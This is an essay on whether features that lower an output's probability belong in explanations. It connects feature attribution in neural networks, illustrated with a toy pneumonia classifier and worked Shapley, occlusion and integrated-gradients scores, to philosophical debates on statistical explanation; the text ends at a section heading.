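# Negatively relevant factors in explanations of neural network outputs

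## What it means for an input to lower an output's probability

A negatively relevant factor is a feature of the input that makes the explained output less probable than it would be under a stated comparison. Many methods explain a neural network's output by listing the parts of the input that mattered, and some of those parts may be negatively relevant. Philosophers of science argued for decades over whether such factors belong in explanations of chance events. The same issue arises in explaining why a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into classes) assigned a particular label.

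For example, a network might take a chest X-ray and a few bedside measurements as input. A patient has an opacity on the X-ray (a pale patch where healthy lung would look dark), a fever and a normal blood oxygen level. The network outputs "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.62. If the patient's oxygen had been low, the probability would have been 0.88. The normal oxygen level lowered the probability, but the network still output "pneumonia". Should an explanation of that output mention the oxygen level?

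In *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*, Sloan, Simpson and Mirmehdi (2025) built a network of roughly this kind. It predicts 26 labels from X-rays taken at several angles, the notes on the request form, and vital signs taken on arrival at the emergency department. They measured how reliably it ranks a patient who has a finding above one who does not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Vital signs alone scored 0.580. Adding them to the images and notes raised the score from 0.903 to 0.916, so vital signs adjust a prediction that rests mostly on the images and notes.

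### From input to probability

A classifier passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) describes applying softmax as common practice when using a trained classifier.

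With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. One can therefore set the "no pneumonia" logit to zero and write the probability of pneumonia as 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the pneumonia logit. Then z is also the log odds of pneumonia.

The chest network is the simplest possible case, a single layer with three inputs, each of which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent:

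z = −1 + 2 × (opacity) + 1 × (fever) − 1.5 × (normal oxygen)

For the patient with all three features, z is 0.5. Switching off one feature at a time gives the other rows.

| Features present | Logit | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity, fever, normal oxygen | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Opacity, fever | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Opacity, normal oxygen | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Fever, normal oxygen | −1.5 | 0.18 |

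The network outputs the more probable class. Removing either the fever or the opacity changes the label from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", while removing the normal oxygen reading keeps the label at "pneumonia" and raises its probability.

Normal oxygen always lowers the logit by 1.5, which divides the odds of pneumonia by about 4.5. Its effect on the probability varies between patients. It lowers the probability by 0.26 for the patient in the example, and by 0.32, from 0.50 to 0.18, for a patient with a fever and a clear X-ray. A report of how much a feature mattered therefore has to name the scale. Cai and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, a feature's effect can even have opposite signs on the two scales.

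The weights in the formula are invented, but their signs agree with clinical data. *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia* (Fischer, Knüsli et al., 2023) analysed 107 patients in Swiss primary care whose doctors suspected pneumonia and ordered an X-ray. Pneumonia was visible in 26 of them (24%). The odds of visible pneumonia were five times as high in patients with a temperature of 37.8 °C or more, and about three times as high in those with an oxygen saturation below 95%. In patients with neither sign, the probability dropped from 24% to 12%. Even so, a little over half of those with visible pneumonia had a saturation of 95% or more. A network that handles such patients correctly will often have to output "pneumonia" even though the oxygen reading is evidence against it.

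### Lower than what?

Saying that an input lowers an output's probability implies a comparison. The table compares each patient with the same patient after one feature is switched from 1 to 0 and the others are held fixed, but other comparisons are possible and give different answers.

A feature attribution method gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define these contributions relative to a baseline, an input with which the actual input is compared. They argue that people already reason this way, since anyone who blames an outcome on a cause implicitly compares it with what would have happened without that cause. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, they suggest a black image as the baseline.

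In the chest example, the obvious counterpart of a black image is the input with all three features at zero, which has a logit of −1. Relative to this baseline, opacity contributes +2, fever +1 and normal oxygen −1.5, which together raise the logit by 1.5 to the patient's 0.5. But a zero for "normal oxygen" means low oxygen, so this baseline describes a person with a clear X-ray, no fever and too little oxygen in the blood. A doctor would more naturally compare the patient with a healthy person, whose oxygen is normal and whose logit is −2.5. Relative to that baseline, opacity still contributes +2 and fever +1, but normal oxygen contributes nothing because both people have it. Changing the baseline therefore removes the negatively relevant factor from the explanation, even though the network is the same.

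The choice of baseline also affects attributions in research practice. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports a test on the Lorenz-63 system, a small three-equation model of chaotic weather. The researchers ran one attribution method on one network with two baselines and got different results for which variables mattered. They regard neither result as wrong, since the two runs answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field. Researchers use all-zero inputs, population averages, samples from the training data and blurred copies of the original image as baselines, and no attribution method works without some such assumption. A statement that normal oxygen "counted against" pneumonia is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the baseline.

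There is also more than one way to remove a feature. One can change only the oxygen value in the patient's record, as the table does. Or one can compare the patient with actual patients whose oxygen is low. Those patients may well have fever and opacities more often too, so part of the difference in probability would come from those other features. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) associate the first method with fidelity to the model and the second with fidelity to the data, and argue that the right choice depends on the application. That seems correct for the chest network, since an engineer checking what the oxygen input does wants the first comparison and an epidemiologist may want the second.

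A comparison between actual patients needs a reference class, the population in which the probability is stated. Oxygen saturation helped to distinguish patients with visible pneumonia from those without it in the Swiss practices. It hardly did so among the emergency patients in *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*. The median saturation there was 95% both in patients with confirmed pneumonia and in those without it, and the middle half of each group fell between 92% and 97%. A doctor can therefore learn something from a normal reading in the first population but very little in the second, although the network's weight of −1.5 would be the same in both.

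Finally, a factor counts for or against a particular output. Normal oxygen lowers the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.88 to 0.62 and so raises the probability of "no pneumonia" from 0.12 to 0.38. Suppose a hospital wanted fewer false alarms and let the network output "pneumonia" only when its probability was above 0.7. The same patient, with the same logit, would then get the label "no pneumonia" because normal oxygen lowers the probability of "pneumonia" below that threshold.

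### Affecting, explaining and reporting

Three questions about the oxygen reading are easy to confuse: whether it affected the output, whether it helps explain the output, and whether a report on the output should mention it.

Once the comparison is fixed, one can calculate whether the feature affected the output. It changed the probability but not the label. In the chest network, one can read this effect directly from the weights because the features' contributions are added together. In a large network, an attribution score is a less reliable guide. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves, for a broad class of methods, that a positive score does not in general mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a score of zero does not mean that the output would stay the same if the feature changed. To find out what a change would do, one has to make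 it and run the network again.

Whether the oxygen reading helps to explain the output depends first on what is being explained. If it is the label, opacity and fever seem sufficient, because they would have produced "pneumonia" with or without normal oxygen, and it is natural to say that the network gave this label despite the oxygen reading. If it is the probability of 0.62, leaving out the oxygen leads to the wrong number, since opacity and fever alone give 0.88. Philosophers have disagreed about how far this second argument extends. Wesley Salmon defined explanatory relevance through statistical relevance, as *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) recounts, and Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, applied Salmon's account to neural networks. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, cite several critics who think it is largely a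 mistake to call attribution scores explanations, because a list of scores is nothing like the statements that make up a scientific explanation. Sarpong and Commey also treat attribution as a narrower task than explanation, in which one prediction is split into contributions from its features.

Whether a report should mention the oxygen is a practical question that depends on what readers will do with the report and how much they can take in. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The model is not a neural network, but, as in the chest example, each term adds a positive or negative amount to the log-odds. It has more than 4,000 terms, so any readable account of one patient must leave out nearly all of them. For lack of space, the paper shows only the six terms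 that raised each patient's risk the most.

The display works well enough for two patients whose probabilities of readmission are above 0.9. One had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, and the display lists that near the top. The third patient had a probability of 0.0873, slightly below the overall rate of 0.0891. The six printed terms, among them a cancer of the womb and a relaxant drug, together add about 0.20 to this patient's log-odds. The model would predict the overall rate if all its terms were removed, so the thousands of unprinted terms must add up to about −0.22. The display therefore shows six reasons to expect readmission beside a slightly below-average risk, but not the terms that offset them. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms do not fully explain a prediction, and describe a complete ordering for each patient, from the terms that raise risk most to those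 that lower it most.

The answers to the three questions can also differ in the other direction. A doctor who suspects that a network relies on the make of the X-ray machine will want the report to state that the make had no effect, if it had none.

### The output and the disease

Explaining the network's output does not by itself explain the patient's illness. Caruana and colleagues give the standard warning in a separate case, a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. They fitted it to the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. In that model, a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk. Rule-based and logistic models had learned the same pattern from similar data in the 1990s. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma directly to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without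 hospital treatment, they would have been in much greater danger.

"Asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" is true of the model, even though asthma does not protect people with pneumonia. A hospital that acted as if it did would send home the patients who most needed hospital care. The 1990s project's neural networks were more accurate than its other models, but the researchers declined to use them on patients, partly because nobody could tell what similar patterns they contained.

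The Swiss data could mislead in the same way, though to a lesser degree. Fischer and colleagues found asthma in none of the 26 patients with visible pneumonia and in 24% of the rest. A network trained on those records might well count asthma as evidence against pneumonia. A likely reason for the difference is that asthma causes breathlessness by itself, and breathlessness was one of the complaints that could qualify a coughing patient for the trial.

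Boge and Mosig distinguish work that aims to explain a model from work that uses the model to learn about the world. They argue that the second aim requires background knowledge and new tests, since the patterns a network exploits may be peculiar to its data. In the chest example, this distinction changes what "lowers" can mean. Pneumonia tends to reduce oxygen levels in the body, so a normal reading is a sign that the disease may be absent, but it does not prevent the disease. Inside the network, the oxygen reading influences the diagnosis, so changing the reading changes the probability of "pneumonia".

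## Whether probability-lowering factors explain events

The dispute about negatively relevant factors grew out of work on how science explains chance events. Carl Hempel, whose account was the leading one in the 1960s, treated an explanation as an argument from laws and particular facts to the conclusion that the event occurred. A statistical law cannot guarantee a single event, so in these cases he required the premises to make the event highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a man who has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. On Hempel's account, the law and the treatment together explain his recovery if most people who take penicillin recover, but not if fewer than half do.

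Wesley Salmon thought this requirement was a mistake, and around 1970 he proposed a model without it. On Salmon's model, an explanation of an event can consist of facts that made the event less probable.

### Salmon's statistical relevance model

For Salmon, an explanation is a collection of facts that bear on an event's probability, and it need not be an argument at all. His basic notion is statistical relevance. Within a population A, an attribute C is relevant to an outcome B when

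P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The formula requires only that the two probabilities differ, so a factor that lowers the probability of B is just as relevant as one that raises it. Birth control pills, for example, are relevant to whether a woman becomes pregnant because they lower the probability, but they are irrelevant for a man, whose probability is zero with or without them.

To explain why a member of A has B, one then gives:

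- the prior probability of B in the whole population, P(B | A);
- a homogeneous partition of the population, with the probability of B in each cell;
- the cell to which this member belongs.

A partition sorts the population into cells so that everyone falls into exactly one. It is homogeneous when any two cells differ in the probability of B and no further attribute would split a cell into parts with different probabilities. The statistician Cosma Shalizi restates the idea compactly in a review of Salmon's 1971 book, *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances* (2022): two cases share a cell exactly when the outcome has the same probability in both. (Statisticians will recognise a close relative of the minimal sufficient statistic.)

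Salmon's example is quick recovery from a strep infection. Suppose that recovery depends only on whether the patient takes penicillin and whether the strain resists it.

| Strain | Treatment | Probability of quick recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Not resistant | Penicillin | 0.9 |
| Not resistant | None | 0.1 |
| Resistant | Penicillin | 0.1 |
| Resistant | None | 0.1 |

The four combinations form only two cells, since the last three rows have the same probability. If half of all patients belong in the top row, the prior probability of quick recovery is 0.5. (The encyclopedia supplies the 0.5 and the 0.1. The 0.9 is there to make the sum come out.)

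Suppose a patient has the resistant strain, gets no treatment and still recovers quickly. Salmon's complete explanation is that the prior probability was 0.5, the cells have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and this patient was in the 0.1 cell. On his model, these facts explain the recovery just as well as the corresponding facts explain the recovery of a patient in the top row.

Salmon's model assigns probabilities to cells and not to single factors, so it does not support the claim that the resistant strain and the lack of treatment were two factors against recovery. If this patient had received penicillin, the probability of quick recovery would still have been 0.1. It would also have been 0.1 if the strain had been ordinary but the patient had gone without penicillin. Only both changes together raise it to 0.9. Yet patients with the resistant strain recover quickly less often than patients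 in general, and so do untreated patients. Whether the strain "counted against" this recovery therefore depends on the comparison, as it did for the normal oxygen reading in the chest network. Salmon's model gives the probabilities for every comparison but does not specify which comparison to use.

### The argument for including negative factors

One can reconstruct the case for putting negatively relevant factors into explanations as an argument with three premises:

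1. An explanation of an event states everything that is relevant to it.
2. A factor is relevant if it changes the event's probability, in either direction.
3. A chancy process explains its improbable results as well as its probable ones.

The first two premises already imply that an explanation must include the factors that lowered the event's probability. The third is meant to answer Hempel's objection that an improbable event has no explanation, so there is nothing to include those factors in.

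Much of the debate has been about improbable results. Suppose a coin's fall is pure chance, and it lands heads with a probability of 0.9 when tossed. If nobody tosses it, it is equally likely to be lying heads up or tails up. If someone tosses it and it lands tails, the toss has reduced the probability of tails from 0.5 to 0.1, so Hempel cannot use the toss to explain the result, though he could have used it to explain heads. Salmon holds that we understand both results equally well, because the toss and the bias are the only things that influence either one.

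Richard Jeffrey argued along the same lines in a paper that Salmon reprinted in his book. If ten tosses of a coin came out HTHTHTHTTH, Jeffrey would say that they were independent tosses of a fair coin and that there is nothing more to explain. Every sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so if low probability ruled out explanation, no sequence could be explained. In another paper in the book, James Greeno measures the strength of an explanation by how much it reduces uncertainty about the outcome. Shalizi remarks that Jeffrey's explanation would score zero on this measure, which is also the highest score possible for such a case.

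The most detailed example comes from Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*. A nucleus of uranium-238 lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so the probability that it will decay within a given year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. Suppose one does decay. The particle that escapes has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the energy barrier around the nucleus is about 24.2 million electronvolts high. Classical physics would keep the particle inside forever, but quantum theory gives it a small probability of getting out. Railton uses quantum theory to derive a law that every such nucleus has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of decaying in an interval of length t, where λ is a constant for uranium-238. He applies the law to this nucleus, then adds in parentheses that it did decay. Railton thinks this explanation is complete, because asking why the nucleus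 decayed despite the low probability assumes that the decay did not happen by chance.

These examples are persuasive, but they do not all support the same conclusion. An event can be improbable without any factor having lowered its probability, as with Jeffrey's sequence. The toss did lower the probability of tails, and the barrier in Railton's example is similar, since a lower barrier would have made the decay more likely. A physicist would include the barrier in an account of the decay because its height helps determine the probability. So a negatively relevant factor can be indispensable to explaining how probable an event was, but this does not establish that the factor explains the event.

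The premise about relevance has the same gap. If we leave out the strain and the treatment, the strep patient's probability of recovery comes out as 0.5 when it was really 0.1. As with the oxygen reading, that is a good reason to include such factors in an explanation of the probability, but Salmon needs them to be part of the explanation of the recovery itself.

### Demanding that the event be probable, or favoured

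Hempel requires a high probability because he thinks an explanation should show that the event was to be expected in the circumstances. A deterministic law makes the event certain, while a statistical law can at best make it highly probable. A doctor who learns that a patient has an untreated infection with a resistant strain will expect a slow recovery, so it seems perverse to cite those facts to explain a quick one.

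Hempel's account does, however, allow an explanation to include factors that lower an event's probability, as long as the event remains probable. He required an explanation to place the case in the narrowest relevant class that current knowledge allows. Railton illustrates this with infectious mononucleosis, in which 99% of patients develop swollen glands. Suppose one patient has had the disease before without any swelling, and that such people have a probability of 0.9 of avoiding swelling again. Hempel must then withdraw the explanation based on the 99%, and if the patient's glands do swell, he cannot explain the swelling. If the patient's history had instead lowered the probability of swelling only from 0.99 to 0.8, Hempel would have had to include the history but could still have explained the swelling.

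Railton's main objection concerns a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black or at any particular red stop, since each stop has a probability of only 1 in 100. Yet the wheel can stop on red only by stopping at one of the red stops. Railton's diagnosis, which Salmon discusses in a history of the subject, *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, is that Hempel had combined two ideas, that an event falls under a law and that one could have expected it. A radioactive decay falls under an exact law even when its probability is close to zero. Railton keeps only the requirement that the event fall under a law.

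Hempel's side still has defenders. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that physicists' explanatory practice, past and present, contradicts the common view that the size of a probability makes no difference to how well it explains. Philosophers now call Hempel's side "elitist" and Salmon's "egalitarian". Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, replies that biology is a better test than physics, and that biologists favoured theories because their probabilities were correct, whether or not they were high.

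There is also an elitist argument from evidence. Suppose a theory gives a coin a probability of 0.7 of landing heads. If the theory explained tails as well as it explained heads, and if explaining a result counts in a theory's favour, then a single tails would support the theory as much as a single heads would. That seems wrong. But the same link between explanation and evidence can also be used against elitism. If someone tosses the coin 1,000 times and gets exactly 700 heads, the result is excellent evidence for the theory, although its probability under the theory is only 0.0275. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, concludes that the link is mistaken, since statisticians test hypotheses about probabilities without asking what those hypotheses explain. That seems right, and it leaves the wheel of fortune as a serious problem for Hempel.

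Bas van Fraassen's alternative does not require a high probability. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which always has a contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. In his example, retold by Salmon, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than Eve, why he ate it rather than threw it away, or why an apple rather than a pear. For van Fraassen, a good answer favours what happened over the other members of the contrast class.

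A fact can favour an outcome while lowering its probability. Suppose an illness can end in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and a new fact about the patient changes these to 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The first outcome has become less probable, but it has moved from second place to first. One could reasonably cite the new fact to explain why the illness ended that way rather than in one of the other two. The test of favouring applies to an answer as a whole, so an answer can include a factor that worked against the outcome and still favour the outcome on balance.

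The strep patient's recovery fails this test. Compared with a slow recovery, a quick one had a prior probability of 0.5, and the facts about the patient lowered that to 0.1. Van Fraassen can say that these facts answer some other question, perhaps why the patient recovered quickly rather than died, but they do not answer the question most people would ask. This verdict matches ordinary judgement better than Salmon's model does. Its drawback is that some chance events have no good explanation relative to the most natural contrast, even when we know everything that influenced them.

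### "Because" and "despite"

Paul Humphreys starts from causes rather than probabilities. In *Scientific Explanation* (1989) he distinguishes contributing causes, which raise the chance of an effect, from counteracting causes, which lower it. His example is bubonic plague, which kills 50 to 90% of the people who catch it if untreated, but only 5 to 10% if treated with antibiotics such as tetracycline. Suppose a man catches plague, takes tetracycline and dies. He died because of the plague and despite the tetracycline, and it would be absurd to say that he died because of both.

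Humphreys turns this into a general form, "A because of Φ, despite Ψ", where Φ lists the contributing causes of an event A and Ψ lists the counteracting causes. Ψ may be empty, but Φ must contain at least one cause, because reasons why the event was less likely to happen don't explain it on their own. Strictly, only Φ explains the event, while Ψ shows whether anything opposed the contributing causes. But Humphreys adds in a note that a full understanding of how the event came about requires the counteracting causes too.

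In most cases, this makes Humphreys and Salmon closer than they seem. Both would mention the tetracycline in a full account of the death, but they differ over whether to call it part of the explanation. Their substantive disagreement is about cases in which every known factor lowered the probability, such as the tossed coin that lands tails. The toss made tails less likely and nothing else is relevant, so Humphreys has nothing to put after "because", while Salmon considers the explanation complete. The strep patient's case is similar as long as strain and treatment are the only factors. In practice, a doctor would suspect that the patient had a strong immune system and would check for one. Humphreys's form has the advantage of showing that something is missing.

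Humphreys also noticed that the right wording depends on what is being explained. Suppose a heater alone would warm a room by 10 °C and an air conditioner alone would cool it by 5 °C, so with both running the room warms by 5 °C. The room got warmer because of the heater, despite the air conditioner. But it got warmer by exactly 5 °C because of the heater and the air conditioner. When a deterministic process fixes an exact quantity, every cause helps determine that quantity, so "despite" no longer applies. The chest network's logit of 0.5 is such a quantity. By this reasoning, the normal oxygen reading explains the logit in the same sense as the opacity does, but belongs after "despite" in an explanation of the label "pneumonia".

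### Explaining the probability and not the event

James Woodward rejects Hempel and Salmon's shared assumption that a theory can explain a single event by giving it a probability below 1. In *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* (1989), he argues that quantum mechanics explains why a particle has a specific probability of getting through a barrier, but not why a particular particle got through. Physicists deduce the probability from the Schrödinger equation, the theory's basic equation, so the explanation is an ordinary deduction. The observed frequencies are evidence that the probability is correct.

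Woodward's best argument is that science loses nothing by this. Physicists can still compare how well theories explain without deciding whether a theory explains single events. For instance, they can say that Niels Bohr's 1913 theory explained the light hydrogen gives off better than it explained how particles get through barriers, which it did not predict at all. The same holds outside physics. Salmon had used statistics on class, religion and family background to explain why a particular boy became delinquent. Woodward thinks such statistics explain facts about populations, such as why crime is more common among young people in cities than in the country.

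Woodward adds an argument from dependence in his 2025 paper. He holds that explaining something means showing what it depends on, and so what would have happened if things had been different. The probability of getting through the barrier depends on the barrier's height and the particle's energy, since changing either changes the probability. A single decay does not depend on its own probability in that way. The atom might have decayed even if the probability had been lower, and might have survived even if it had been higher.

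Woodward accepts that chancy events can have causes. The standard example is paresis, a late effect of syphilis. In the version that philosophers discuss, about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and nobody else does. If a man has paresis, his syphilis explains it, because he would not have paresis without it. This reasoning does not depend on the low probability of 0.25. Woodward then supposes that the man was also exposed to a second cause, which alone would have given him a 0.1 chance of paresis, and that the two causes together gave him a 0.35 chance. The syphilis made paresis much more likely, but the man might have developed it anyway, so Woodward says we cannot conclude that the syphilis explains it.

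Even a factor that raised the probability can fail this test, so one that lowered it will fail. The strep patient would have been more likely to recover quickly with an ordinary strain and penicillin, so we cannot say that the quick recovery depended on having neither, although its probability of 0.1 did. Woodward's view therefore excludes negatively relevant factors from explanations of events but requires them in explanations of probabilities.

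People do ask why a particular patient recovered or a particular atom decayed, and they will be disappointed to hear that only the event's probability has an explanation. Still, Railton's explanation of the uranium decay only deduces its probability and then adds that the decay took place. It is hard to see how this addition explains anything, since the questioner already knew it. Railton answers that it places the decay in its causal history, as the realisation of a physical possibility, and so allows the account to continue to whatever the decay caused. That is useful to know, but it is closer to describing the decay than to explaining it.

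### One explanation for opposite outcomes

Salmon himself raised the best-known objection to his model, which is that it lets the same facts explain both an event and its absence. If the patient in the 0.1 cell had recovered slowly, the prior probability, the partition and the cell would all have been the same, so Salmon would have given exactly the same explanation. He accepted this consequence and granted that many people would find it unintuitive.

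Most rival accounts avoid the problem of the same factors explaining either of two opposite outcomes. Hempel can explain only an outcome with a high probability, and two opposite outcomes cannot both have one. Van Fraassen avoids the problem because no answer can favour both a quick recovery over a slow one and a slow recovery over a quick one. For Woodward there is only one thing to explain, because a probability of 0.1 for a quick recovery and one of 0.9 for a slow recovery are the same fact, so whatever explains the first explains the second.

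Humphreys answers that if the plague patient had lived, the explanation would have been that he survived because of the tetracycline, despite the plague. Both factors are present in both cases, but the plague explains his death and the tetracycline explains his survival, so neither explains both outcomes. Salmon's model cannot draw this distinction because it records only the patient's cell, and an infected, treated patient belongs to the same cell whether he lives or dies.

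Hicks and Wilson (2021), in *How chance explains*, defend a position closer to Salmon's. They hold that the setup of a chancy process explains its outcome, and that the chance explains why the setup does so. Their example is bohrium, an element to which they give a half-life of about a minute, so that its atoms are almost certain to decay within a few hours. They say that if a sample did not decay, the way it was prepared would explain that too, though only partially. Their distinction between two contrasts makes this easier to accept. The setup can explain why the improbable outcome occurred rather than not occurring, but not why it occurred rather than a more probable one, which often nothing can explain.

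Hicks and Wilson's proposal works well for a die. The throw explains why the die shows a five rather than no result, and nothing explains why it shows a five rather than a two. The proposal works less well with only two possible outcomes. Once someone has tossed a coin, "tails did not occur" and "heads occurred" are equivalent, so an explanation of why tails occurred rather than not occurring would also have to explain why tails occurred rather than heads. Hicks and Wilson can still say that the toss explains why tails occurred rather than no outcome at all. But few people who ask why an untreated patient recovered quickly want to know why the illness had an outcome.

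The objection therefore counts against saying that the 0.1 cell explains why this patient recovered quickly rather than slowly, but not against including the strain and the missing treatment in an account of the recovery. Humphreys's account includes both, and the objection does not apply to it.

### From statistical relevance to causes

Salmon later gave up the idea that statistical relevance explains anything on its own. According to Woodward, by 1984 Salmon thought scientific explanation had two stages. A scientist first assembles the statistical relevance relations, much as in the original model. The scientist then uses them as evidence for claims about the causal processes that produced them, and only these causal claims explain.

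The reason for the change is that many different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable but does not cause it, since falling air pressure causes both. Salmon had hoped to handle such cases by noting that the barometer becomes irrelevant once one knows the air pressure, but later work on causal inference showed that this does not work in general. Shalizi makes the related criticism that Salmon's formulas do not distinguish the probability of an outcome among cases that happen to have a feature from its probability when someone gives cases that feature. Salmon knew the difference, however, and appealed to it in his discussion.

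Statistics can misclassify whether a factor raises or lowers the probability of an event, as with asthma in the pneumonia records that Caruana and colleagues analysed. On Salmon's original model, having asthma helped place a patient in a cell with a lower risk, so it belonged in the explanation when such a patient died. On his later view, asthma is a clue to the real counteracting cause, intensive care. An explanation of the death would then have to mention the intensive care, and might mention asthma as the reason for it.

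Salmon gave up the claim that a change in probability is enough to make a factor explanatory, but he could still accept some factors that lower a probability. Humphreys quotes him in 1984 as still taking seriously the idea that a cause need not raise the probability of its effect. The second premise in the argument for including negative factors would now have to be that a factor is relevant if it is a cause that raises or lowers the probability.

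### Relevance and salience

The remaining premise is that an explanation states everything relevant, which is very hard to do. Humphreys imagines a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer. Cosmic radiation from a nearby star, a trait inherited from a great-great-grandfather and particles from a smokestack in Oregon may all have slightly changed the probability of the cancer. If an explanation must give the correct probability, leaving out any of these makes it false, and nobody has ever given a true explanation of a death from lung cancer. Humphreys concludes that an explanation should cite only real causes but need not cite all of them or give a probability.

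Railton responded by distinguishing the explanations people give each other from the complete account, which he called an ideal explanatory text. It would contain all the causes of an event and the laws and mechanisms that connect them to it. Nobody writes such a text, but an ordinary explanation can succeed by supplying part of it. The premise then holds for the ideal text, and the smoker's doctor can say "smoking" without saying anything false.

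The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the idea of an ideal text makes explanation too easy, because not all information about the text is an explanation. Hicks and Wilson find the text itself too broad, because it mixes the causes of an event with information about why those causes had that effect. They regard the latter as the explanandum of a different explanation.

Salmon found the idea of an ideal text useful because it separates relevance from salience. The ideal text contains the factors that are objectively relevant to an event, while their salience depends on the interests and knowledge of the person who asks. If the resistant strain lowered the patient's chance of a quick recovery, it belongs in the ideal text whether or not anyone cares about it. A researcher who wants to know how people overcome resistant infections will ask about the strain first, but a relative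 who only wants to know whether the patient is well enough to come home may have no use for it.

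## How attribution methods score evidence against an output

Most standard feature attribution formulas give a negative score to a feature that is evidence against the output. Some designers drop the minus sign or replace the score with zero. The chest network is small enough for most of these scores to be worked out by hand. The calculations below compare the patient with the all-zero baseline, for which the probability of pneumonia is 0.27.

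### Formulas that keep the sign

The simplest method is occlusion. One removes a feature, runs the network again and subtracts:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here x is the input and f is the output being explained, which can be a logit or a probability. The score is negative if the output rises when the feature is removed. Applied to the logit, occlusion gives opacity, fever and normal oxygen the same scores as before, +2, +1 and −1.5.

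When occlusion is applied to the probability, the scores are 0.44, 0.24 and −0.26. They add up to 0.43, but the probability is only 0.35 higher than the baseline's. The two figures differ because a feature's effect on the probability depends on which other features are present, and occlusion measures each effect only with all the others present.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed integrated gradients so that the scores always add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. One moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates each feature's effect on the way:

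score of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

The derivative is the rate at which the output changes as feature i increases, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from baseline to input. If that change is positive, the feature gets a negative score when increasing it lowers the output on average along the line.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, reach the same total differently. One starts with the baseline and adds the input's features one at a time, noting how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The score is the average of that change over every possible order. With n features, and with S standing for the set of features already present:

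score of feature i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The chest network has three features and so six orders. For normal oxygen, the calculation is:

| Already present | Probability before | Probability after | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.08 | −0.19 | 2/6 |
| Opacity | 0.73 | 0.38 | −0.35 | 1/6 |
| Fever | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.32 | 1/6 |
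| Opacity and fever | 0.88 | 0.62 | −0.26 | 2/6 |

The weighted average is −0.26. The same procedure gives the other two Shapley values below. All three methods give the same scores for the logit, because each feature always adds the same amount to it.

| Method, on the probability | Opacity | Fever | Normal oxygen | Sum (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.24 | −0.26 | 0.43 |
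| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.24 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.20 | −0.26 | 0.35 |

The Shapley values add up to the 0.35 rise in probability only if the negative score is included. Without it, the other two add up to 0.62. By coincidence, 0.62 is also the patient's probability of pneumonia, so a reader who saw only the scores for the opacity and the fever could easily think that those two findings accounted for the whole prediction.

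*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes scores of this kind for language models. It explains the log-probability of an entire response, including the model's written reasoning. It computes this log-probability twice for the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the words under study masked, and distributes the difference among those words. Ordinary derivatives describe tiny changes, so they would not add up to a difference this large. Instead, at each operation in the network, *DeltaTrace* divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input, then multiplies these slopes backwards through the network to the prompt. If an operation multiplies two quantities that both changed, each gets half of their joint effect. Words that made the response more probable get positive scores, and words that made it less probable get negative ones. Adding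 the scores gives a total for a sentence or passage.

### Relevance propagation and its two weights

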